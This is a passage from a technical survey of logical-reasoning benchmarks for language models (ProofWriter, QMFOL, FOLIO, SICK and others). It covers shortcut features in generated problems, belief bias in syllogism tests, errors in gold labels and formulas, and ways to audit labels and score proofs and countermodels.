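ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, uses the same kind of rules as RuleTaker. Three other benchmarks change the logic or the wording. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which can describe imaginary creatures in invented words. *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers more of first-order logic. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates much deeper problems and uses a language model to write the sentences.

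| Benchmark | Logic | Depth | Wording | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | Facts and if-then rules, with "and" and "not" | 0–5 | Templates, with one paraphrased dataset | True, false |
| ProofWriter | The same | 0–5 | The same | True, false, and "unknown" in the open-world version |
| PrOntoQA | Chains of rules such as "Every impus is a dumpus" | Up to 5 | Templates, with real or invented words | True, false |
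| LogicNLI | "And", "or", "not", "if", "if and only if", "all", "some" | Up to 5, with extra tests at 6–10 | Templates, corrected by hand | Entailment, contradiction, neutral, paradox |
| QMFOL | The same words except "if and only if", with properties but no relations | 5–20 | A language model, checked with a solver | True, false, unknown |

**RuleTaker and ProofWriter.** Adjustable depth lets researchers train a model on short problems and test it on longer ones. A RoBERTa model that Clark and colleagues trained on problems up to depth 2 scored 99 percent at depth 2, 71 percent at depth 3 and 37 percent at depth 5. Another, trained up to depth 3, scored 98 percent at depth 5. Both models would have had nearly perfect scores if tested only at their training depth.

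Knowing the proof of every answer also lets researchers test whether a model changes its answer when the proof no longer holds. Clark and colleagues took true statements and deleted a sentence necessary to prove each one, which changed the correct answer from true to false. The model trained on all depths changed its answer only 81 percent of the time, although it scored 99 percent on the ordinary test.

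When crowd workers rephrased RuleTaker's simple facts and rules, the same model's accuracy fell to 67 percent overall and 25 percent at depth 4. A model also trained on paraphrases scored 99 percent, so the new wording was learnable.

But the paraphrases weaken the guarantee that the labels are right. One set of facts became "Charlie has green teeth and rough skin. People also notice his blue eyes." If the underlying formulas describe Charlie as green, rough and blue, a careful reader can object that green teeth don't make a person green. More natural wording brings back some of the ambiguity that generating problems from logic was supposed to avoid.

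As in LoNLI, many of ProofWriter's questions aren't independent of each other, because they share the same facts and rules. Its deepest closed-world dataset has about 100,000 questions but only 4,935 sets of facts and rules, or about 20 questions per set.

In one PrOntoQA problem, Alex is a zumpus, and the model must decide whether Alex is hot. The rules lead from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and then dumpus, and no dumpus is hot. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, got as far as "Alex is a dumpus", but then followed a different rule to a dead end and continued with "Numpuses are jompuses", which isn't in the problem. It can't have remembered this as a fact about the world, since the creatures are invented. The drawback is that people don't write about such creatures, and short sentences of the form "Every A is a B" cover very little of English.

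LogicNLI's rules are more varied, but some are awkward to read, such as "Harold being alive is equivalent to Alan being grieving." RoBERTa scored 68 percent and people scored 77.5 percent, while guessing would score about 25 percent. Tian and colleagues counted a question as correct if one of the nine students they recruited got it right, so a typical student may have scored lower. People may therefore have trouble following the text even when logic guarantees that the labels are correct.

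LogicNLI's labels also don't quite match first-order logic. "Paradox" means that the premises prove both a statement and its negation. In first-order logic, premises that prove a contradiction prove everything, so every hypothesis about them would be a paradox, but LogicNLI applies the label only to particular statements.

Like ProofWriter's, its program reasons only from conditions to conclusions, so some of its neutral labels may be wrong too. In one problem, Harold is distinct and not worrisome, and a rule makes "worrisome and drab" equivalent to "colorful and distinct". If Harold were colorful, he would also be worrisome, so he isn't colorful. The correct label for "Harold is colorful" is contradiction, but such a program would label it neutral.

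**QMFOL.** Zheng and colleagues restrict the logic to properties of single things, so "The dog is big" is allowed but "The dog chases the cat" isn't. Unlike full first-order logic, this part has a procedure that always determines whether a conclusion follows. They can separately vary the depth, the number of "and"s and "or"s, the number of irrelevant rules, and the topic. Their benchmark has 2,880 problems.

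A DeepSeek model writes each problem in English, then translates the English back into formulas. The solver Vampire computes a label from these new formulas, and the program keeps the problem only if that label matches the original. Because two translation errors could cancel out, Zheng and colleagues also read 50 problems, and they found no mismatches. With no errors in a random sample of 50, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

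Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0 percent and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, scored 97.4 percent. Neither did noticeably worse on the deepest problems, so the best models of early 2026 were already close to the maximum score on QMFOL. Weaker models did worse when the problems contained more irrelevant rules. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 77 percent with no irrelevant rules to 50 percent with 20. To check whether the longer text caused this drop, Zheng and colleagues added about the same amount of meaningless filler to the original problems. Qwen3-32B still scored 76 percent, so the irrelevant rules themselves caused nearly all of the drop.

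### High scores without the right method

Problems can contain clues to their labels even when a solver computes those labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using very simple problems about a person called Alice. Each problem has facts such as "Alice is happy", rules with up to three conditions, and a question about one further property. The label is true if the facts and rules prove that Alice has that property, and false otherwise. The properties are adjectives chosen at random, so their meanings don't matter.

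Zhang and colleagues generated these problems in two ways:

- **Rules first.** The program picks facts and rules at random, then computes which properties they prove.
- **Labels first.** The program decides at random which properties will be true, then picks facts and rules that fit.

Either method can produce any problem of this type, so someone who can apply the rules should do equally well on both. The table shows the accuracy of BERT models trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from one method.

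| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Each model was nearly perfect on new problems from the method it was trained on, but its accuracy on the other method's problems fell nearly to chance in some cases. Training on problems from both methods didn't solve this. The resulting model scored 96 percent at depth 6 on the mixture, but 55 percent after Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first method so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

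Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand so that each layer carried out one step of reasoning, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. BERT was therefore large enough to solve these problems, but training had not produced weights that did so.

They think that BERT relied on features that correlate with the label, such as the number of rules. When the program sampled the rules first, the statement was provable in 50 percent of problems with 38 rules and 93 percent of problems with 80 rules. An extra premise can make a statement provable but can never cancel an entailment, so problems with more rules tend to be labeled "true" more often, though the strength of the correlation depends on how the program samples. For the same reason, the "neutral" label in a three-label benchmark tends to become rarer as the number of premises grows.

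To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rules-first data in which the number of rules no longer predicted the label, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the original model scored 88.3 percent on this version, compared with 95.5 percent on the original data. They conclude that the model had been using the number of rules. But the new problems also seem to be a little harder, since even a model trained on them scored 2.6 points lower on them than on the original problems. The use of the number of rules would then account for roughly two thirds of the original model's drop.

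Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on labels-first problems from 57 to 68 percent at depth 6. The number of rules therefore accounted for part of the gap, but most of it remained.

The experiment doesn't show how well current language models reason. A model that answers from a prompt, without training on a benchmark's labels, has had little chance to learn that benchmark's correlations. But developers also train models on generated logic problems, and for those models a high score on more problems from the same generator is weak evidence of reasoning. Problems from a second generator that samples differently would be a much better test.

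### Why the clues are hard to remove

The obvious remedy is to discard problems until each feature is equally common with both labels, but this quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature have the more common label. To end up with as many balanced problems as before, the program has to generate about 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for three features of their rules-first problems:

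| Problems with... | Share labelled true | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts and a certain average rule length | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times as many |

Each added feature makes the label easier to predict, so fewer problems have the rarer label. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 80, required 5.6 million problems and 20 hours of computing. Going up to 110 would have required over 100 times the original number of problems. Zhang and colleagues call it infeasible to remove all these features, also because nobody can list them all in advance.

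Their argument applies to random sampling followed by deletion. A benchmark builder can avoid much of the difficulty by generating problems in closely matched pairs, one true and one false, with the same number of facts, rules and conditions.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, came to a similar method after an early mistake. In each of their problems, a model has to decide whether a query such as A → F follows from five rules such as A → B. In the first version, the rules in every true problem formed an unbroken chain from A to F, and the program made false problems by inserting an extra letter that broke the chain. A small model learned to solve these problems, but Maltoni and Ferrara found that it was counting the different letters, since true problems had six and false ones had seven.

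In the new version, the program first writes a false problem and then changes only the query to make a true one. Given the rules A → B, B → C, C → K, D → E and E → F, for example, the query A → F is false because the chain from A ends at K, while A → K is true. Both problems contain the same rules and the same seven letters. Without the clue, models trained only on true and false labels did little better than guessing on new problems, but models that also trained on written-out reasoning steps learned the task.

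With the new recipe as printed, however, the program sometimes puts the extra letter at the start of a rule, which would give K → D instead of C → K. Nothing then leads to K, so A → K would be false. Running a solver on the finished problem is safer than relying on the recipe alone.

The wording of QMFOL's conclusions may also reveal their labels. Its program makes a false conclusion by negating a true one, and the negation of "Every A is B" is "Some A is not B". For example, one true conclusion begins "For every food item, if...", while a false one begins "There exists an animal such that...". GPT-5.4 evidently didn't use this cue with its reasoning turned off, since it labeled 88 percent of the false conclusions unknown. A model trained on such problems might learn to use it, and a hypothesis-only baseline would show how much the wording reveals.

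### True, false or nonsense content

The same argument can be about birds, imaginary creatures or bare letters, and the choice affects what the test measures. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take the strictest position, using only meaningless symbols. They argue that familiar content lets a model retrieve an answer or use a memorised shortcut. These methods are useful in practice but make reasoning ability harder to measure.

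As evidence, Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 99.5 percent of a 2025 mathematics exam but only 6 percent of the problems in one of their proof-writing tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved 22 percent of those problems. The exam required answers and the task required proofs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content. Symbolic problems also contain no ordinary language, so success on them alone can't support a claim about inference from it.

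Invented words are a compromise, because they keep English grammar but remove anything a model might remember about the subject. (LogicSkills, a benchmark discussed in the section on scoring proofs, also compares problems in ordinary and nonsense words.) Another option is to use real words but vary whether the conclusion is true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, do this with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion:

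| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The argument about whales is valid because if both premises were true, whales would walk. Its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The argument about roses has a true conclusion, but the premises don't support it, since the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that mice are insects.

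Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone with a strong belief bias would reject the argument about whales and accept the one about roses. Psychologists documented the effect in people long before language models existed.

A benchmark that contains only believable valid arguments and unbelievable invalid ones can't detect belief bias, because a system could get every item right by ignoring the premises and judging only whether the conclusion is believable.

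### Measuring belief bias

Poddar and colleagues wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They gave all 160 to 14 language models. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when validity and believability agree, minus its accuracy when they conflict.

The four most accurate models had a bias of less than 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 100 percent when the two agreed and 99.2 percent when they conflicted. The bias averaged 10.8 points across all 14 models and was highest, at 46.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

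The highest figures are misleading, because Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. "Some zimons are not glorps" is neither believable nor unbelievable, but half of the 160 items are of this kind. Their totals imply the following numbers of items:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 58 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 64 |

A program that always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of the 82 items where the two labels agree (78 percent) and 20 of the 78 items where they conflict (26 percent). It would show a "belief bias" of 52 points, even though its answers don't depend on the content.

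Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this program, accepting 16 percent of the valid arguments and rejecting about 98 percent of the invalid ones. The next table compares each model's reported bias with the bias it would have if it accepted and rejected arguments at its usual rates regardless of content. The expected figures follow from the item counts above and each model's accuracy.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected | Reported bias | Expected without any effect of content |
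|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 98% | +46.9 | +42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 91% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 100% | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 46% | −13.7 | −24.7 |

Nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's bias comes from its tendency to answer "invalid". Replacing real words with nonsense changed its answer for only 8 percent of the syllogisms, which also suggests that content had little effect. Gemma 3 27B tends to answer "valid" instead. Its reported bias is negative, but 11 points higher than this tendency would predict, so Gemma may well be biased towards believable conclusions.

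The finding that the best models show almost no belief bias still holds, because they got nearly everything right. For weaker models, a fairer measure would leave out the nonsense items and compare how often a model accepts believable and unbelievable conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments. The nonsense items can serve as a separate baseline.

### A competition on content and form

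SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to this problem. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid and pick out the premises relevant to a conclusion, in English and other languages. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) puts the number of languages at 12. The HABIB_TAZ team trained its system on syllogisms from a rule-based generator, so Zhang and colleagues' warning about learning from generated problems applies to that system.

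The task combines accuracy (Acc) with a "content effect" (CE) in a single score:

CS = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible arguments. Each difference is balanced for the other feature, so the uneven numbers in Poddar and colleagues' data don't skew it. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a content effect of zero indicates believability didn't influence the answers.

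However, a large content effect doesn't show that a system's answers depend on content. A system that always answers "invalid" ignores the content, but it gets every invalid argument right and every valid one wrong, a difference in accuracy of 100 points. Plausibility makes no difference to its accuracy, so its content effect is the average of 100 and 0, or 50 points.

The combined score also depends heavily on the units. The formula gives 34 for an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 5, both in percentage points, but 0.91 when the same figures are written as 0.95 and 0.05. A combined score is therefore hard to interpret unless accuracy and content effect appear alongside it.

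### Answering from remembered facts

QMFOL isolates the effect of content better because it presents the same logical structures in four topics. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning varied by less than 2 points between topics. DeepSeek V3.2, in reasoning mode, scored 97 percent on problems about universities but 78 percent on problems about mathematics. In 17 percent of the mathematics problems, it gave a wrong answer even though it had solved problems with the same structure in all three other topics.

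Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek used mathematical facts that weren't in the premises. In one problem, one premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The gold label is "unknown", but DeepSeek answered "true" because Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are therefore odd.

Whether this is an error depends on which kind of entailment the benchmark tests. The conclusion follows semantically, because Mersenne numbers are odd by definition, but not formally, because formal entailment doesn't depend on what "Mersenne number" means. Zheng and colleagues had told the model that wrote the sentences to choose independent properties, and these two aren't independent.

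The solver couldn't detect this, because it processes only two unrelated symbols. A builder who uses real words therefore needs someone to check whether the words' meanings add a premise that the formulas leave out. Alternatively, the builder can use the prompt to tell the system to treat the words as arbitrary labels, in which case DeepSeek's answer would clearly be wrong.

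## Checking the gold labels for errors

A solver's label is reliable only if the formulas it works on correctly translate the English. In FOLIO, the best-known benchmark that pairs human-written English with first-order logic, people wrote the formulas, and many of them are wrong.

### Where FOLIO's labels come from

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) designed *FOLIO* to combine natural wording with labels that a program could check. Students and researchers with training in logic spent 980 hours on it. For 304 of the 487 stories, they wrote their own premises and conclusions, using ideas from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, they filled in templates such as "All M are P. All S are M", which the team built by chaining syllogisms. The writers also translated every sentence into a formula, and reviewers added common knowledge that the reasoning needed. An inference engine then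 checked the formulas against the labels.

In one story, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of five of those types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" (the remaining type) is therefore true, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false. "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because the premises don't mention Joey.

FOLIO became a standard test because it was much more varied than the template-based benchmarks. It has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker, and its conclusions take up to seven reasoning steps. It was also hard at the time. GPT-4 scored 64 percent with eight examples in the prompt, while people who knew first-order logic scored 96 percent and people who didn't scored 62 percent.

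In one of the paper's own examples, the gold label depends on a missing premise. The premises are that employees who manage their time well are efficient, efficient employees perform better than others, employees who perform better have more chances of promotion, and James doesn't have more chances. The gold label for "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is false, which is right if James is an employee, but that isn't among the premises. GPT-4 answered "unknown", which is correct on a strict reading, and was marked wrong. A solver wouldn't reveal the gap if the formulas left out the word "employee".

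### The 2026 audit

For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two reviewers with mathematical training checked FOLIO's validation data by hand. They also checked 100 test items from MALLS, a set of about 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. MALLS's developers had described its test items as human-checked.

| | FOLIO (275 items) | MALLS (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 |
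| of which: broken syntax | 29 (10.5%) | 3 |
| of which: wrong meaning | 88 (32.0%) | 39 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 |
| Ambiguous sentence and wrong formula | 37 (13.5%) | 19 |

The 275 FOLIO items consist of 73 stories and 202 conclusions. All the premises of a story, about six sentences on average, count as one item, so one wrong sentence makes the whole item wrong. By this count, 117 items, or 43 percent, are wrong. If each has only one wrong sentence, 18 percent of the roughly 640 sentences are wrong. The item rate is more relevant to anyone who runs a solver on whole stories, because one wrong premise can change the label of every conclusion.

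The reviewers also corrected 17 of the true, false and unknown labels. This is 8.4 percent of the 202 conclusions, which are the only items with labels. The paper describes it as 8.4 percent of the dataset, but 17 out of all 275 items is 6.2 percent. With a sample of this size, the error rate in the rest of FOLIO could plausibly be from 5 to 13 percent.

When the reviewers ran the solver Z3 on the original formulas, its answer differed from the given label for 18 percent of the conclusions, or about 36. That was twice the number with wrong labels, so a mismatch more often indicated a bad formula than a bad label. In about 2 percent of cases, the label depended on background knowledge missing from the text. FOLIO's own check with an inference engine had evidently missed many errors.

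Many of the ambiguous sentences contain "either ... or". Suppose that Bonnie either sings or dances, and that she sings. We can conclude that she doesn't dance if "either ... or" rules out doing both, but not otherwise. FOLIO's writers had a rule that it does, but the test doesn't state it. Similarly, "some pets" can mean at least one or at least two, and "if" in a definition can mean "if and only if". A benchmark builder can settle most of these cases by stating the conventions in the prompt.

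### A reversed formula

One MALLS sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." These are the original formula and the corrected one, slightly simplified:

- **Original:** vacation(x) and relaxing(x) → scenery(x) and activities(x)
- **Corrected:** vacation(x) and scenery(x) and activities(x) → relaxing(x)

The original has the "if" the wrong way round. To see what this does to labels, add a premise about a trip that Ana took:

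| Ana's trip was... | Conclusion | Label from the original | Label from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a vacation with beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities | It was relaxing. | Unknown | True |
| a relaxing vacation | It had beautiful scenery. | True | Unknown |

A solver that used the original formula would get both labels wrong, and a second solver would produce the same labels. Both would correctly work out what follows from the formula, but a solver can't check the formula against the sentence it is supposed to translate.

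Spelling mistakes can prevent a solver from combining rules. In a FOLIO story about a school club, one rule uses the name "highSchoolDances" and another uses "highSchoolDance". A solver treats these names as unrelated, so it may answer "unknown" where the English sentences support a definite answer.

### What the corrected formulas changed

Three language models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected FOLIO data:

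| Model | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

These scores are for translating English into logic. Each model received a sentence and a list of symbols to use, and its formula counted as correct if Z3 found it equivalent to the reference formula. The models weren't asked whether a conclusion followed. When models are asked that, correcting 17 of 202 labels can change a score by at most 8.4 points.

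Even for translation, better reference formulas may not explain the whole gain, because the models also received a corrected list of symbols. The original list for the school club, for example, would have included both "highSchoolDance" and "highSchoolDances" with nothing to indicate which one the reference used. Comparing only the items whose symbols stayed the same would show how much of the gain came from the better reference formulas.

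The corrections also widened Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini from 2.5 points to 12.7, so wrong references had hidden most of the difference between them. This fits an earlier paper, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), which found that flaws in the datasets and scoring methods can distort measurements of how well models translate.

### Repairing FOLIO with a solver

Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, tried to clean FOLIO mostly automatically. They ran the solver Vampire on each item's formulas and compared the result with the given label. If the two differed, one language model looked for translation errors, another rewrote the formulas, and Vampire ran again. This repeated until the result matched the given label. Items that still didn't match after a set number of attempts went to manual review.

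Of the 203 validation conclusions, 154 matched immediately, 10 matched after repair and 39 needed manual review. Ni and colleagues flagged only 1.5 percent of the labels (about 3) as potential errors, compared with 17 in the human audit.

The method is likely to miss wrong labels because it treats the given label as the target. Suppose the first item about Ana's trip had the reversed formula and the wrong label "unknown". The solver's result would match the label, and the item would pass. If the formula were correct, the solver would return "true", and the models would look for a translation error that didn't exist. They could then get the expected label only by making the formula wrong. The loop helps find missing brackets and misspelled names, but a person still has to compare the formula with the sentence.

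The same problem affects a tool for checking models' reasoning in *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The tool translates the reasoning into logic and tries again if the result contradicts the gold label. It failed on 32 percent of answers to FOLIO problems, compared with about 1 percent on two template-based benchmarks. Zheng, Li and colleagues attribute most failures to bad translations, but a good translation of a mislabelled item would also count as a failure. They list seven FOLIO training items with annotation errors, so the errors aren't confined to the validation data.

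Ni and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the cleaned data. It scored 73.9 percent when it reasoned in English and 86.7 percent when it wrote code for a solver. The model received only the English text both times, so the cleaning could have affected its scores only through the very few labels that changed, not through the repaired formulas.

### SICK and its corrections

SICK has no formulas. Its labels contain errors mainly because nobody told the annotators whether the two sentences in a pair were about the same person or event. Five crowd workers labelled each pair. They saw one example of each label and didn't know that the sentences came from picture captions.

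*Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag", which were labelled neutral. That label is correct if the sentences may be about two different women, and a solver would give the same label. But SICK labels "A man is laughing" and "A man is crying" a contradiction, which is correct only if both sentences are about the same man. Some pairs were labelled contradiction in one direction and neutral in the other, although contradiction should be symmetric for sentences that can be true.

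Researchers then corrected the labels in several rounds. In 2017, researchers relabelled many of the asymmetric pairs, using the rule that the two sentences in a pair are about the same people and events whether they use "a" or "the". Another team later looked at about 400 pairs where the corrected and original labels differed and found problems with roughly 100.

For the 2019 paper, twelve graduate students with detailed guidelines relabelled 224 pairs in both directions and explained their answers. Their labels differed from the originals 17 percent of the time. They agreed less when it was hard to tell whether the sentences shared a subject or event (62 percent, against 77 percent for other pairs). Their explanations showed that the guidelines hadn't fully worked. One student chose contradiction for a pair about two sumo wrestlers fighting and a man riding a water toy because "the subjects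 and activities are completely different". The guidelines were meant to make such pairs neutral.

In their full re-annotation in 2022, Kalouli and colleagues used five logic-based programs to decide which pairs people should check. These programs answer entailment or contradiction only when they find evidence for it, and otherwise answer neutral. The team therefore accepted an original label of entailment or contradiction if at least three programs agreed with it, but required all five for neutral. This saved a lot of work, though any mistake the programs shared with the original annotators would have been missed.

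By their counts, the new logical label differs from the original for 1,064 of the 9,927 pairs, or 10.7 percent, though the paper reports about 9 percent. Two thirds of the changes, 699 pairs, are from neutral to contradiction. Many of those neutral labels are mistakes only under the same-event rule, which SICK's workers never received. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditors also publish the rules they applied.

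### How wrong labels limit a score

If 8 percent of the gold labels are wrong, a system that always reasons correctly will score 92 percent. A system that scores 95 percent must have given the wrong answer on some of the mislabelled items. More generally,

score = (1 − e) × a + e × r,

where e is the share of wrong labels, a is the system's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and r is the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. With e = 0.08 and a perfect a of 1, a score of 0.95 requires r = 0.03 / 0.08, or 37.5 percent. If a is 0.99, r has to be 49 percent.

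Lower scores are uncertain too. A system that scores 90 percent on this test could be right on anywhere from 82 percent of the items, if it reproduced every wrong label, to 98 percent, if it reproduced none. The gap between two systems could be off by up to 16 points, but only if one reproduced every wrong label and the other reproduced none.

This has happened on SICK. The original labels match the new logical ones on 4,352 of the 4,927 test pairs, so a system that always gave the new label would score 88.3 percent on the original test. RoBERTa, trained on the original labels, scored 90.5 percent on the original test and 83.9 percent when scored against the new labels. These results imply that it gave the original label on about three quarters of the 575 pairs where the two sets of labels differ. It had learned the original annotators' habits from the training data.

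The same thing seems to have happened on MALLS. With 42 of 100 formulas wrong, a perfect translator would score about 58 percent on the original data, but Gemma scored 66. It must have matched several formulas that the reviewers rejected, probably because its list of symbols came from those formulas. If a formula left out part of the sentence, the list had no symbol for that part either.

FOLIO's human experts scored 96 percent on the test data, but a perfect reasoner would score under 92 percent if those data had the same share of wrong labels as the validation data. So either the test data have a smaller share of wrong labels, or the experts made some of the same assumptions as the writers.

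### Which items to review first

Reviewing every item takes a lot of work, so *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* also tests whether a language model can put the items in a useful order for review. The model is given a sentence, its formula and the list of symbols. It outputs "yes" (the formula is correct), "no" or "?", and adds a correction unless the answer is "yes". People then review the items with unreadable replies first, followed by those marked "?", "no" and finally "yes".

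Reviewers who checked FOLIO items in random order would have to check 76 percent of them before 90 percent of the formulas were correct. With Gemma's help, they would have to check about 20 percent of the items in FOLIO and about 5 percent in MALLS. More than 97 percent of the formulas that Gemma approved were correct. These figures come from a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, and part of the reduction comes from accepting Gemma's corrections without reviewing them. Weaker models helped less. With GPT-4o-mini and one of its best prompts, reviewers would still have to check 46 percent of the FOLIO items.

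An audit of a benchmark's labels could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Write down the rules.** State whether the sentences share a scene, what "either ... or" means, and which background knowledge counts.
2. **Estimate the error rate from a random sample.** Two people label each item without seeing the gold label, each other's answers or any model's answers. Suspicious items can't provide this estimate, because they contain more errors than the rest.
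3. **Run the automatic checks.** Look for formulas that a program can't read, names that differ by a letter, premises that can't all be true, and contradictions that hold in only one direction. Compare the solver's label with the gold label.
4. **Order the remaining items.** Start with those that failed an automatic check, then take those where a model is unsure, then those it rejects. It also makes sense to move up any item on which several strong systems agree on an answer other than the gold label.
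5. **Compare each formula with its sentence.** Correct the formula before running the solver again, and don't keep changing it until the old label comes out.
6. **Check some of the approved items.** If a random 100 contain no errors, the error rate among the approved items is probably below 3 percent.
7. **Report disagreement from before any discussion.** The FOLIO reviewers differed on whether a formula was correct for 9.1 percent of items, and on whether a sentence was ambiguous for 10.2 percent. Each of them checked the other's half after a first review, so two independent reviews might have differed more. Publish both reviewers' first answers, and keep wrong labels, wrong formulas, missing premises and ambiguous sentences in separate counts, each with its denominator. Where competent reviewers still disagree, mark the item as disputed instead of counting it as an error.
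8. **Publish scores on the old and new labels.** Also give each system's score on the changed items alone, since a system that still matches the old labels there has probably learned the errors.

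## Scoring proofs, countermodels and consistency as well as answers

Even when every gold label is right, a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning, partly because the system may have guessed it. If a system works out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n equally common labels, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. A system that solves 60 percent of a set of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest would therefore score 80 percent on average. With three labels, it would have to solve 70 percent to get the same score.

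A model can also reach the right label through a bad argument. Zheng, Li and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter in which GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona is not big. It argued that Anne is big, which was true but irrelevant, and still gave the right answer.

A benchmark can ask for a proof or a counterexample, which is harder to get right by accident than an answer alone. It can also check whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent.

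### Translation, countermodels and validity

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, test three skills that a single label mixes together:

- **Translation.** The model turns a sentence such as "All raths are uffish" into a formula. The solver Z3 accepts any formula that is logically equivalent to the reference.
- **Countermodel construction.** The model describes a situation in which an invalid argument has true premises and a false conclusion.
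- **Validity judgement.** The model reads three to five premises and picks out which of six conclusions must be true.

A countermodel can be very small. The invalid argument "All raths are uffish. Zindle is uffish. Therefore Zindle is a rath." has one with only two objects, 0 and 1. Only 0 is a rath, both objects are uffish, and "Zindle" names 1.

1. The only rath is 0, and 0 is uffish, so the first premise is true.
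2. Zindle is 1, and 1 is uffish, so the second premise is true.
3. Zindle isn't a rath, so the conclusion is false.

A random answer to this toy problem would be right about one time in five, since 6 of the 32 possible answers work. The test problems have three things and include relations such as "chased", which can each hold among those things in 512 ways, so a random answer is very unlikely to be right.

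The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models tested. Rabern and colleagues classify Qwen3-32B and o3 as models trained for reasoning.

| Model | Validity | Translation | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 73 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2 | 78 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 74 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 84 | 89 |
| o3 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 98.7 |

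Rabern and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-4o may judge validity correctly without reliably working out the logical form of the premises or looking for countermodels. That is possible, but picking out a valid conclusion requires only a proof, so a model can stop once it finds the one conclusion that follows. In 58 percent of the wrong answers on validity, the models chose the right conclusion along with at least one that doesn't follow, which suggests that they were better at finding proofs than at ruling conclusions out. GPT-4o's correct answers on validity may therefore rest on real proofs, but its 86 percent score is poor evidence that it can show why a conclusion doesn't follow.

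Each translation and validity problem came in an English version and a version with nonsense words. The ten models' average scores were nearly the same on both: 83.0 percent in English and 84.4 percent in nonsense for validity, and 70.7 and 69.2 percent for translation. The models evidently didn't need familiar words to follow the structure. However, this comparison can't detect belief bias, because the English sentences describe things people have no firm beliefs about, such as donkeys kicking monkeys.

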